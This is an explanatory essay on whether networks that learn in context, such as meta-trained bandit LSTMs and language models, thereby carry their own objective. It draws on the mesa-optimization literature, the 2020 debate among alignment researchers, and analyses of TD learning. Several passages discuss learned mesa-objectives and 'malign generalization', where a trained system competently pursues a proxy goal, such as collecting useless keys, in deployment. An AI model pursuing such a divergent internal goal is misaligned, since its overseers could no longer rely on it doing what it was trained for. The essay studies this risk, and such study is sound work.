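# Whether a learned learning algorithm entails a learned objective

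## What is a learned learning algorithm, and what could its objective be?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights through a procedure, usually gradient descent, that measures how badly the network does on some data and adjusts each weight to improve the result slightly, repeating this many thousands of times. Some networks keep getting better at new tasks after training ends and their weights are frozen, because training has given them a procedure for learning from their inputs. Such a network is a learned learner, unlike the ordinary picture of a trained network, which only applies what it has already learned. The procedure by which a learned learner's internal state changes in response to data is its learning rule.

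Large language models are the familiar example. Given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task in its input, a model can often do the next one without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, called this "in-context learning", and the name is still used. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the now usual view of it as two loops. An outer loop of gradient training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks, and an inner loop, which runs entirely while the model is in use, adapts its internal representations to the current task.

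Programmers wrote the outer loop's objective, but it is much less clear whether the inner loop has one. If it does, and that objective can differ from the one the programmers wrote, then knowing how a network was trained would not be enough to know what objective it learned.

### A network trained on bandits

A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot-machine levers ("arms"), each with a fixed payout probability that the player does not know. Each pull used to learn about the other arm leaves one fewer for the arm that looks better so far. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 of these problems. For each problem, they drew the two payout probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and held them constant for 100 pulls.

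Their network was recurrent (an LSTM with 48 units), which means that it passes its activations, the numbers its units compute at each step, on to the next step, where they can serve as memory. Before each pull it received its last choice, the reward from that choice and the number of the pull. It received nothing that identified the bandit, and its activations went back to their starting values whenever a new bandit began. With $\theta$ for the weights, $h_t$ for the activations before pull $t$, and $a$ and $r$ for choices and rewards, the whole system is

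$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t).$$

Outer training changes $\theta$. Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) in which the network also learns to predict the reward still to come. Each update raises the probability of choices that turned out better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. Leaving aside discounting and a term that encourages random choices early in training, the updates push the weights towards a high value of

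$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t\right],$$

the expected total reward on a bandit $b$ drawn from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. No fixed preference for one arm can do well on this measure, since each arm is the better one half the time. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, worked out the same idea in the same month, and they explain why learning should be the result: where different tasks call for different strategies, an agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in, so it has to take its past actions and rewards into account. Nobody needs to write "estimate the odds" anywhere in the code.

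Wang and colleagues then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new bandits, so only $h$ could change. If the left arm gives a reward on the first pull, the reward enters as an input and changes the activations, which change the probabilities of the next choice. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, rebuilt the experiment, averaged the activations over 100 runs for each of several reward probabilities, and compressed them to two dimensions. The paths all begin at one point and end in different regions, depending on those probabilities. Choices also took longer to settle when the two arms rewarded at similar rates, as expected of anything that learns from noisy evidence.

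The frozen network lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two hand-designed bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, the Bayesian optimum for the problem. These results average the best 5 of 100 training configurations, so they are evidence of what the method can achieve, not of how a typical run performs. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. With the weights fixed, a payout could affect later choices only through that input.

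Duan and colleagues describe the weights as encoding the fast learning algorithm and the activations as storing its current state on the present task, roughly like a program and its variables. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that the two stages of learning in this design can be separated in theory, but a single network carries out both. Training can also enforce the separation. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* holds the weights still for a session of 500 choices and updates them only afterwards, so any learning from one choice to the next has to happen in the network's activity.

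The two learning procedures need not resemble each other. Gradient descent shaped the weights over thousands of bandits, while the procedure it produced adapts within a single bandit. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that an inner algorithm may differ from the outer one in its learning rate and way of updating, and may have built-in assumptions that the outer one lacks.

Statisticians call those built-in assumptions a prior. A Bayesian who considers every payout probability equally likely starts with an estimate of 1/2 for each arm, and after $s$ payouts and $f$ failures holds an estimate of $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, so one payout moves it to 2/3. A different prior would give different estimates after the same pull. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on bandits in which the two probabilities always summed to one, so that a payout on the left was evidence against the right. These networks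 did better than the original on bandits with that link and worse on bandits without it. Both papers from 2016 use "prior" for the distribution of training tasks. The implicit prior of a learned learner is slightly different. It consists of the assumptions that the learner's predictions reveal, and it may match the training distribution only roughly.

Meta-training is outer training on many related tasks, arranged so that the network comes to learn new ones quickly. Most language models are not trained this way. They are trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) stress in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that some of them develop the ability to learn from context without being explicitly trained for it. The bandit example still applies. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno,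 Binz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a series of two-armed bandit tasks in its input and found that the series changed the model's prior over what the next task would be like, again with no change to the weights.

### Four things called an objective

Ask what the objective of the frozen bandit network is, and at least four different answers are available.

One is the training objective, $J$, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the base objective. It is part of the training code, and nothing needs to compute it once the weights are frozen. This is easy to miss in the bandit case because Wang and colleagues fed each reward both to the network as an input and to the algorithm that tuned the weights. After freezing, only the network receives the reward, as input data like the number of the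 pull.

An inner loss is a measure of misfit to the data in the current input, which the learner's updates reduce. Suppose the activations hold an estimate $q$ of each arm's payout rate. A natural measure of misfit is the squared error over the pulls so far,

$$L_t(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s<t}(r_s - q_{a_s})^2,$$

and a gradient step on the latest error gives the update $q_a \leftarrow q_a + \eta\,(r - q_a)$, which moves the estimate for the arm just pulled a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards what happened. Whether the LSTM does anything of the kind is an empirical matter. But notice what sort of quantity this is. It is low when the estimates fit the data, and an accurate estimate of 0.1 is as good by its lights as an accurate estimate of 0.9. Nothing in $L_t$ favours payouts.

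An inner goal is a criterion over outcomes that the network uses to select its actions or outputs. For the bandit network, the obvious candidate is total payout over the remaining pulls. A network with that goal would, in some form, compare the total payout it expects after pulling left or right, and choose the arm with the higher one. Another program could keep exactly the same estimates and update them in the same way, but always pull the arm with the lower estimate. It would have the same inner loss but the opposite goal. Training on $J$ is very unlikely to produce such a program, but the example shows that an inner loss and an inner goal are different things.

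A system's behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from its choices alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Anyone who watched the bandit network shift towards the better arm would conclude that its objective is to collect payouts. They would conclude the same about a table that listed the network's response to every possible history of choices and rewards, because it would behave identically. Such a table would be too large to build, since the hundredth pull alone would need $4^{99}$ entries, around $4 \times 10^{59}$. Hubinger and colleagues add that arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, though it may only be the trivial one of doing what it does.

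### Optimizers, mesa-optimizers and a bottle cap

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Hubinger and colleagues, whose definitions are narrower than common usage. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects.

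Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to illustrate how something can be a product of optimization without being an optimizer. The cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search and represents no objective. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues think the same is true of most image classifiers, which training has selected for low error but which do not generally search for anything themselves.

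A network could, however, run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the one with the best predicted result. When outer training (the "base optimizer") produces such a network, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from what they give as the Greek for "below", by contrast with "meta". Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to select among possible outputs, so a network that runs no search has no mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion outer training found that led to good performance in training; no programmer specified it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that this constrains the mesa-objective only loosely, because it has to agree with the training objective only on the training data. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red"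 earn the same reward, and they lead to different behavior only when a blue door appears.

These definitions can be applied to a learned learner in two ways. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameter settings for ones that score well. If the bandit network searches through possible estimates for those that fit its pulls, then the objective of that search is an inner loss. But they define the mesa-objective as a criterion for choosing among outputs, and the network's outputs are pulls, which suggests an inner goal. Later authors have not consistently distinguished the two readings. Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-objective" for a squared-error loss on the sequence so far, which is an inner loss. *From Frege to chatGPT* calls the inner learning loop itself "mesa-optimization", and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment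 and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the emergence of mesa-optimization depend on whether a model can implement a learning algorithm in its weights. Under that usage, a learner has an objective by definition, even if no one has looked for one inside it. Hubinger and colleagues were more guarded, calling the work of Wang's and Duan's groups the closest thing in existing research to producing mesa-optimizers. Researchers still dispute whether such learners meet the definition.

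The question is whether a learned learning rule implies an inner loss, an inner goal, both or neither. A single system with a learned learning rule but no inner goal would refute the claim that such a rule entails an inner goal, but training might still usually produce the two together.

For the bandit network, each answer describes different machinery. With only an inner loss, the network's updates would make some estimates fit the data better, and a fixed mapping would turn those estimates into pulls without comparing any outcomes. With only an inner goal, the network would compare the likely outcomes of pulling each arm, but its activation updates would not reduce any measure of misfit. With both, it would fit its estimates to the data and then choose pulls based on the payouts those estimates predict. The rule "repeat the last arm if it paid, otherwise switch" seems to have neither, since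 it appears to fit no estimates and compare no outcomes, yet it beats random play on average and needs to remember only one pull. Because $J$ depends only on the pulls, outer training could in principle produce any of these, if the pulls earn enough.

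## Does learning from the input make a network an optimizer with its own objective?

A short argument suggests that the differences between these programs hardly matter. On this view anything that learns already has an objective, because having one is part of being a learning algorithm:

1. A network that keeps improving at new tasks with its weights frozen runs a learning algorithm.
2. Learning algorithms are optimizers.
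3. Every optimizer has an objective, which it represents internally.
4. So the network has an objective. Outer training found it and no programmer wrote it, which makes it a mesa-objective.

The argument does not depend on the size of the network or on the kind of task. If it is sound, it applies to the 48-unit bandit network as much as to a large language model.

### What the original definitions support

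Hubinger and colleagues give some support for each step. They count learning algorithms as optimizers, and by their definition every optimizer represents an objective. In a footnote, they also cite work by Duan's group as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

Their remarks on meta-learning come closest to the full argument. They say Wang's group claims to have produced a network with its own *optimization* procedure. But the reasoning they summarise is that a network that solves very varied tasks without retraining must have its own *learning* procedure. This supports the claim only if learning algorithms are optimizers, which is the point in question.

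They also say only that such research came closest to producing mesa-optimizers, not that it had produced any, and two other passages seem to count against the view that learned learning algorithms always optimize. One says that there need not always be a mesa-objective, but it concerns learned algorithms in general, including image classifiers. Someone who accepts the four steps can therefore agree with it and still hold that learned *learning* algorithms always optimize.

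In the other passage, Hubinger and colleagues set aside meta-optimization, where the task is itself optimization, as when researchers train a system to tune gradient descent. They concede that this produces a learned optimizer of a sort, but they reserve "mesa-optimization" for networks that end up optimizing because it helps with some other task. By that test the bandit network is a candidate mesa-optimizer, because $J$ rewards payouts, not learning itself. But the test concerns the purpose of the training, not the contents of the network. Two teams could arrive at identical weights, one by training for good learning and the other by training for payouts, and only the second would have a candidate mesa-optimizer. So the exclusion narrows the paper's topic but doesn't count against any step of the argument.

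### Choosing hypotheses and choosing outputs

The word "objective" is ambiguous here, because it can refer to a learning algorithm's criterion for choosing parameters or its criterion for choosing outputs. When Hubinger and colleagues say that learning algorithms are optimizers, their example is ordinary machine learning, where gradient descent searches over weights. The ambiguity doesn't matter in that case because the weights are also gradient descent's output, so the two criteria are the same.

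Inside a learned learner the two come apart. Suppose that the bandit network really does search for estimates that fit its pulls. Those estimates are an intermediate product, and what it delivers is a pull. Write $w$ for a hypothesis about the current task, $D$ for the data so far, $L$ for the misfit and $g$ for whatever turns a hypothesis into an output:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w L(w; D), \qquad y = g(\hat w).$$

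The search in this formula is over $w$. A mesa-objective is by definition a criterion for selecting among values of $y$, and the formula contains no such selection unless $g$ performs one.

A defender can try to close the gap by carrying the score over from hypotheses to outputs. Give each output the misfit of the best-fitting hypothesis that would lead to it,

$$S(y) = \min_{w\,:\,g(w)=y} L(w; D).$$

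The network's actual output always has the lowest $S$, so in a sense the network does select outputs by a criterion. In an example with five pulls of the bandit, the left arm has paid out twice in three pulls and the right arm has paid nothing in two. With the squared-error loss, the best estimates are 2/3 and 0, and their misfit is 1/3. If $g$ is "pull the arm with the higher estimate", then pulling left scores 1/3. Pulling right requires an estimate for the right arm at least as high as the left arm's. The best such estimates are both 2/5, with a misfit of 0.6, so left has the lower score. If $g$ is instead "pull the arm with the lower estimate", the data, the loss and the estimates are unchanged, but the two scores swap and right has the lower one.

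So the preference for payouts came entirely from $g$, not from the misfit. The four steps cannot establish whether $g$ compares expected payouts or is only a fixed mapping. They establish at most that there is an inner loss, and treating that as an inner goal changes the meaning of "objective" partway through the argument.

The gap matters less for a pure predictor. If a network fits a line to the points in its input and reads off the next value, the line determines the output, so it is reasonable to call the fit its objective. But this objective concerns only data the network has already received, and it doesn't rank the possible consequences of making the prediction.

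Hubinger and colleagues saw a related problem. They worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and say in a footnote that they simply assume search gives a system enough structure to make coherent objectives likely. They think this assumption is reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

Whether learning algorithms are optimizers depends on what counts as search. The Bayesian who estimates a payout rate as $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$ keeps two counts and does one division, without comparing rival estimates. Gauss–Jordan elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, also computes its answer without trying candidates. Some alignment researchers use "search" for any general procedure that takes in an objective and returns something that scores well on it, while others require the procedure to evaluate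 alternatives. The broad usage makes it nearly a matter of definition that learning algorithms are optimizers, whereas the narrow usage makes it an empirical claim about each network. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is meant "in a very mechanistic way", as a matter of what search the system runs internally, which favours treating the claim as empirical.

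### The exchange of 2020

Alignment researchers publicly debated much of this in 2020. The debate began when Adam Scholl published notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, and on a 2018 paper by Wang, Botvinick and others. Botvinick's group had trained networks much like the bandit one and reported that a second reinforcement learning algorithm, which nobody had set out to build, had emerged in their activations. Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce such systems. Daniel Kokotajlo read the post and found it remarkable that learning continued with the weights frozen. He thought this made mesa-optimization seem likely and hard to avoid.

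Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was exasperated, because he considered this basic theory. In his view, any decent training algorithm should find a policy close to the best one available, and the best policy on a bandit explores and then exploits. He saw no difference in principle between this and a network that plays the video game Pong and looks at where the ball is before moving the paddle. People describe the bandit network as learning and the Pong network as reacting because bandits have their own literature, with named "learning algorithms".

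Shah then asked what people meant by the likelihood of mesa-optimization. If they meant the chance that a network's weights encode a search algorithm, he thought the results were almost no evidence, because they showed good behaviour, which many different internal algorithms could produce. If they meant the chance that a trained policy will learn without gradient descent, he could not imagine how an intelligent system might fail to do that.

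Scholl disagreed at first. He pointed out that the researchers themselves had been surprised, that most of them had published on machine learning before, and that Duan's group had described their own result in similar language. He also found it hard to picture how a network could solve unfamiliar mazes quickly and reliably without doing something that deserves to be called search, and joked that he had become a "search panpsychist". Shah was willing to say that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but he objected to people changing their minds because of it. He replied that if "search" is broad enough to cover any quick adaptation, then every generally intelligent system trained this way is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can make that more probable.

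This seems right, though "close to no evidence" is perhaps a little strong. Behaviour can rule out some explanations when the network is small. A complete table of responses to a hundred pulls would not fit into 48 units, so the bandit network must be doing something much more compact. But keeping a pair of counts for each arm is also compact, and it needs no search. Kokotajlo became less sure of his claims after reading Shah. Hubinger also agreed that the results were not evidence about the models' internal structure, which puzzled Scholl, since Hubinger's own paper had singled out this line of research. The two positions are consistent if the paper's "closest" meant that these systems do at run time what a mesa-optimizer would also have to do, but not if it meant that somebody had found the search.

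### Search, control and a run of rainy days

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. He had earlier distinguished two things that people call optimization. In *selection*, or search, a system looks through several possibilities and picks one. In *control*, a system such as a thermostat or a missile's guidance continually steers towards a target and can't try several courses and keep the best. Nevan Wichers had commented that Scholl's example might need only a simple heuristic that, nine times out of ten, picks the image that has given the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise picks at random. Demski took him to be claiming that the network might be a controller that does no search.

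Two cases of control complicate the argument. A rocket's guidance computer can store an explicit target and a model of its own flight, and correct its course without comparing complete alternatives. It would have something very like an inner goal but would not meet the definition of an optimizer. Wichers's heuristic steers towards payouts without representing any target.

Demski thought a network running reinforcement learning internally would be more worrying than a thermostat, since it could adapt to new situations and produce novel behaviour. He offered two reasons why training might nest one reinforcement learning algorithm inside another. The outer algorithm might learn too slowly or adapt its speed poorly, so that an inner one that adjusts its own learning rate does better. Or rewards might be so sparse that an internal reward signal with faster feedback helps. Demski thought the first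 reason more likely, but only the second would give the network a new standard of success.

He also doubted that anything of this kind had to be going on. In his example, a predictor is trained in a place that is usually sunny, where rain always comes in pairs of days. It learns to expect a second wet day after the first, which nobody would call learning to learn. If rainy spells instead vary in length, so that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, the frozen predictor does better on the "rainy day task" after seeing one rainy day than it did before. This already looks a bit like learning from a single example.

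Then let the chance of more rain grow with the length of the spell. Demski gave no figures, but suppose that after $k$ rainy days in a row the chance of another is

$$P(\text{rain} \mid k) = \frac{k+1}{k+2},$$

which is 1/2 at the start, then 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. A predictor that has absorbed this regularity improves with each wet day. Its loss on the next one, measured as $-\log_2 P$, falls from 1 bit to 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32. The weights are frozen and the errors keep shrinking, which is what people had found so striking in the bandit network. Yet all the predictor needs is the length of the current spell and a fixed formula. The formula is also the Bayesian estimate from the bandit example with $s=k$ and $f=0$. Someone who began each spell knowing nothing about how likely rain was, and learned from every day of it, would make identical forecasts. On these sequences no test of behaviour could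 tell the person who knows the climate from the person who is learning about the spell.

In Demski's last version, all the parameters drift. For a while sun and rain alternate, then long spells become more likely to end than short ones, then the weather repeats a pattern of two wet days and one dry. A predictor that copes with all this starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm, but Demski saw no need for a second agent or a model within a model, since the predictor may just have a very good model of the weather. Once the weather is varied enough, training can probably find a general method of adapting more easily than it can store each regularity, and Demski was willing to say that the result might then count as mesa-optimization. He wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for systems past that point, and had no idea whether the reinforcement learning examples were past it. Another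 participant doubted that such a point exists and thought the difference was one of degree, like that between warm and hot water.

The amount the predictor has to track changes along the sequence, but the predictor never starts to prefer one kind of weather.

### Why the learning ends up inside the network

Hubinger proposed another reason why learning might appear inside a network. A reinforcement learning algorithm can change the weights only after the network has acted and received the reward. If acting well within an episode requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself.

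Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was not convinced, since an engineer could update the weights after every pull, and he suspected that networks would still learn to learn. Hubinger restated the point more abstractly. If every feasible program that comes close to the best policy must perform some operation $X$, then the network has to perform $X$ itself, because gradient descent processes each situation only after the network has answered. Mikulik accepted the logic but could not see how $X$ could be learning if everything has to happen within one time step. Learning suggests a lasting change, and any lasting change shows up at the next step, by which time the weights could have changed too. Hubinger gave the example of language modelling, where a model has to infer the writer's aim from the prompt before it can continue the text. Mikulik granted that this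 is learning in the everyday sense, but he did not think it followed that the model contains a reinforcement learning algorithm.

His own, more modest explanation was that outer training produces a network that tracks the past in its activations because gradient descent is bad at tracking it in the weights. To play a bandit well, an agent needs sufficient statistics, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the choice. Here that is the number of payouts and failures on each arm. An agent without memory could store this summary only in its weights, which gradient descent changes in small local steps that may not suit the purpose. A recurrent network can keep the summary in its activations, where updates aren't limited to such steps.

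There is a more quantitative argument of the same type in Hubinger and colleagues. They suppose an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Outer training has $P$ bits of "optimization power", where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of such narrowing for itself costs $f(x)$, and the rest of the budget has to stretch over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives a total of

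$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and outer training picks the $x$ that makes this largest. One more bit at run time is worth buying as long as it costs less than $N$ bits of training, so the more varied the environment, the more work moves into the network. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

It does suggest why meta-training produces learners, but $x$ measures how far the network narrows things down, not the method it uses. For example, a network can work out which of two arms pays better just by keeping counts, and this narrows "always left" and "always right" to one policy, which is one bit. Hubinger's $X$ doesn't specify a method either. It would imply an inner goal only if $X$ were the comparison of possible outcomes, on a task that no feasible program could do well without it. Chess and Go may be such tasks. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that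 a network that played chess well without built-in search would have had to learn something like tree search, but no one has a similar argument for two-armed bandits.

### Learning a task or locating it

The 2020 argument also extended to language models, where it is less obvious that there is any learning algorithm. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* uses the term "meta-learning" but explicitly leaves open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns from its training data. In *GPT-3*, the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist (2020) thought this left the main question unanswered and used the paper's arithmetic tests to show why.

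The tests gave the model up to 50 solved sums before the one it had to do. The model might have a general ability to learn formal systems from examples, in which case it should do equally well on a made-up arithmetic in which the plus sign means something else. That would be learning, and nostalgebraist thought it would be astonishing to find in a language model. Or the model might have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text and use the examples only to identify the current task as doing sums. People have since called this *task location*, meaning that the model uses the prompt to find the right task among the many it can already do.

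If GPT-3 was only locating the task, it is strange that it needed 50 examples, since it is hard to see what the fiftieth sum could add to the other forty-nine. nostalgebraist imagined a perverse rival hypothesis that agrees with addition 98% of the time. If the model weighs the two hypotheses as a Bayesian would, each ordinary sum multiplies the rival's odds by 0.98, and fifty of them multiply the odds by $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. The fifty examples are therefore only weak evidence against the rival, and anyone who dismisses it does so because it was implausible from the start. Subtraction, on the other hand, is usually ruled out after one example. When the candidates are familiar and distinct, the first few examples should rule out most of the wrong ones. nostalgebraist noted that on one set of language benchmarks, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none and then hardly improved.

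Another plot in the GPT-3 paper, however, showed larger models gaining more from extra examples. The paper also describes a test in which the model received definitions of invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and had to use them in sentences. It succeeded in all six attempts. The model cannot have seen the invented words in training, although it had surely seen many definitions followed by examples. nostalgebraist found this result more remarkable than most of the benchmark results and was baffled that the paper made so little of it. In a later review of the post, he still thought that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had caused a lot of confusion. These results are from a 2020 model and do not settle what later models do.

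Demski used the distinction to question whether GPT-3 runs a learning algorithm at all, which is the starting point of the four-step argument. He admitted that the boundary is very fuzzy. For example, a parody of Harry Potter in a new style is a new task that draws almost entirely on old knowledge. The Bayesian calculation also shows why the boundary is fuzzy. Choosing among known tasks and learning an unknown one can use the same rule for revising beliefs, and differ only in how many hypotheses the model has and how specific they are. Revising a belief about the task doesn't give the model a goal in either case.

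Demski did reject one argument for separating language models from the bandit network, which is that GPT-3 has no recurrent memory in which to store what it learns. GPT-3 does lack that memory, but it has access to the whole text and can work out its conclusions again for every token. The writer Gwern Branwen argued more strongly that, because a recurrent state is only a summary of the history, a large enough network with access to the full history can compute whatever the summary would have held.

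### Widening the term, or dropping it

Some people concluded that "mesa-optimizer" was the wrong term to be arguing about. Matthew Barnett had already pointed out that it may not fit humans, although Hubinger and colleagues use them as their main illustration. He argued that people rarely consider more than three or four options before they act, and that most of their effort goes into coming up with those few. He doubted that they score even these against any explicit function. When a critic objected that terrorists planning an attack search among plans, Barnett agreed that someone who lists the options with their costs and picks the cheapest would qualify, but he did not think this describes walking around or looking for food.

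His other example was a small feedforward network in a maze game called Chests and Keys. Going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward there, so the network learns to do that, and it can use a rule such as "follow the wall until a key comes into view" without running any real search. In an environment where keys are useless, it will still collect them competently. Barnett recommended the term "malign generalization", which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk, for cases like this, where a system trained on one objective does something else in deployment and the result is worse than if it had simply failed. Shah agreed, and thought the danger was that a system's abilities might carry over to new situations while its objective (roughly, its behavioural objective) did not.

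Richard Ngo had similar doubts about the new vocabulary. Demski had begun to speak of "mesa-controllers", and Ngo could not see what this added to "competent policy". It seemed clearer to him to say whether a competent policy searches, learns, does both or does neither. He ended up unsure whether "mesa-optimization" picks out a special class of systems. He asked whether it is still useful to call a policy a mesa-optimizer if it receives a gradient update every minute, or every hour. Demski replied that he perhaps wanted to capture the idea of a competent policy that looks beyond its immediate output.

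Shah's usage sets a low bar for having an objective. Learned learners have one, but so does the key-collecting network, which learns nothing after training, so learning to learn no longer explains why a network has an objective. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* was sympathetic to Barnett but thought he was giving up too much. He said people confuse two of the paper's claims. The first is that agents are well described as optimizers, which he was happy to give up. The second, which he wanted to keep, is that a system's own goals can differ from the reward that shaped it, however those goals are built. Barnett worried that researchers who take the paper's definition at face value may put their effort into tools for reading the objective out of a network, which will be of little use if the network has no explicit objective.

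## Does every learning rule minimise something?

A network could learn as though it had an objective without representing one explicitly. Water running into a valley doesn't represent a goal, but it follows the slope of the ground, so anyone who knows the valley's shape can predict where the water will collect. If every learning rule followed the slope of some function in this way, every learned learning algorithm would have something like an inner loss, however it worked internally. Some learning rules provably don't follow the slope of any function. Nearly all learning rules do in a looser sense, but only because that sense is a very weak condition.

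### A test for slopes

Suppose that a learner's state is a list of numbers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, and let $F_i(\theta)$ be the average change that its learning rule makes to $\theta_i$. The rule is gradient descent on a loss $L$ if $F_i = -\partial L/\partial\theta_i$ for every $i$. Differentiating once more gives second derivatives of $L$, and for smooth functions these come out the same in either order, so

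$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Some $L$ exists exactly when the Jacobian of $F$, the table of these rates of change, is symmetric everywhere. Symmetry means that raising $\theta_j$ changes the update to $\theta_i$ by exactly as much as raising $\theta_i$ changes the update to $\theta_j$. A single unequal pair therefore proves that no $L$ exists.

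A rule with only one number to update always passes. So does the bandit rule $q_a \leftarrow q_a + \eta(r - q_a)$ if a coin decides which arm to pull, because neither estimate then affects the other's update. But bandit players usually choose their own arms. Write $\pi_a(q)$ for the probability of pulling arm $a$ given the current estimates, and $p_a$ for its true payout rate. The average update is now

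$$F_a = \eta\,\pi_a(q)\,(p_a - q_a),$$

and a higher estimate for the left arm slows down learning about the right one. If the choice depends on the difference between the estimates, the two cross terms match only where both estimates are wrong by the same amount. So even this very simple rule stops being gradient descent once the learner acts on what it has learned.

### Temporal-difference learning on a cycle

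A more famous failure is temporal-difference learning, or TD, a standard method for learning how good situations are, which researchers also report finding inside trained networks. The *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, with a reward $k$ steps further ahead counting only $\gamma^k$ as much. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The agent keeps an estimate $v_s$ for each state, and after moving from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$ it makes the update

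$$v_s \leftarrow v_s + \alpha\,(r + \gamma v_{s'} - v_s).$$

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses its own estimate of the next state's value as part of the target for the current state, so it can learn from every move without waiting for all the later rewards. It changes $v_s$ in proportion to the error $r + \gamma v_{s'} - v_s$, as gradient descent on the square of that error would. But gradient descent would also push $v_{s'}$ in the opposite direction, and TD leaves $v_{s'}$ alone, so TD is not gradient descent on the squared error.

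It could still be the gradient of some other function. To check, take three states that always follow each other in a cycle, 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, with a reward of 1 for the last move and a discount of 0.9. The agent spends a third of its time in each state, so (leaving out the step size $\alpha$) the average update is

$$F = \tfrac13\left(0.9v_2 - v_1,\;\; 0.9v_3 - v_2,\;\; 1 + 0.9v_1 - v_3\right).$$

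Raising $v_2$ by 1 adds 0.3 to the update of $v_1$, but raising $v_1$ adds nothing to the update of $v_2$, because state 2 never leads directly to state 1. The Jacobian of the update is therefore not symmetric, so no function has this update as its gradient.

The failure also shows up if we hold $v_3$ fixed, move $(v_1, v_2)$ around a square from (0,0) to (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back, and add up how strongly the update pushes in the direction of travel. The total is 0.3. If the update followed the slope of some function, the total would be zero, because the function would have the same value at the start and end of the path.

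The entries differ because the agent moves in only one direction. In general, the entry for states $s$ and $s'$ is $\gamma\,\mu(s)P(s,s')$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time spent in $s$ and $P(s,s')$ is the chance of moving from there to $s'$. The entries match if the agent makes each move as often as its reverse, which makes the chain "reversible". If the agent is equally likely to move from each of the three states to either of the others, both entries are 0.15 and the rule passes the test. With only two states, the rule always passes, since the agent has to come back before it can make the same move again.

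Ollivier (2018) proved in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that for reversible chains the average TD update is exactly gradient descent on a measure of error in the value estimates, even when a neural network supplies them. TD accounts for the effect of the next state's estimate on the current one but ignores the reverse effect, and in a reversible chain the two effects have the same statistics. Ollivier acknowledges that the condition is restrictive. It can hold for an agent that wanders over a map and can retrace any step, but it fails if the agent can do something irreversible, such as breaking an object.

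### Moving towards a minimum without following the slope

TD works on the three-state cycle all the same. With small steps the estimates settle at the true values, about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain this by showing that the average update moves towards the minimum of a particular quadratic function, although it doesn't take the steepest way down. Their result covers estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, which includes one value per state. Writing $e_i$ for the error in $v_i$, their function for the cycle is

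$$f = \tfrac{0.1}{3}\left(e_1^2+e_2^2+e_3^2\right) + 0.15\left[(e_1-e_2)^2+(e_2-e_3)^2+(e_3-e_1)^2\right].$$

One part measures the errors themselves and the other measures how much they differ between neighbouring states.

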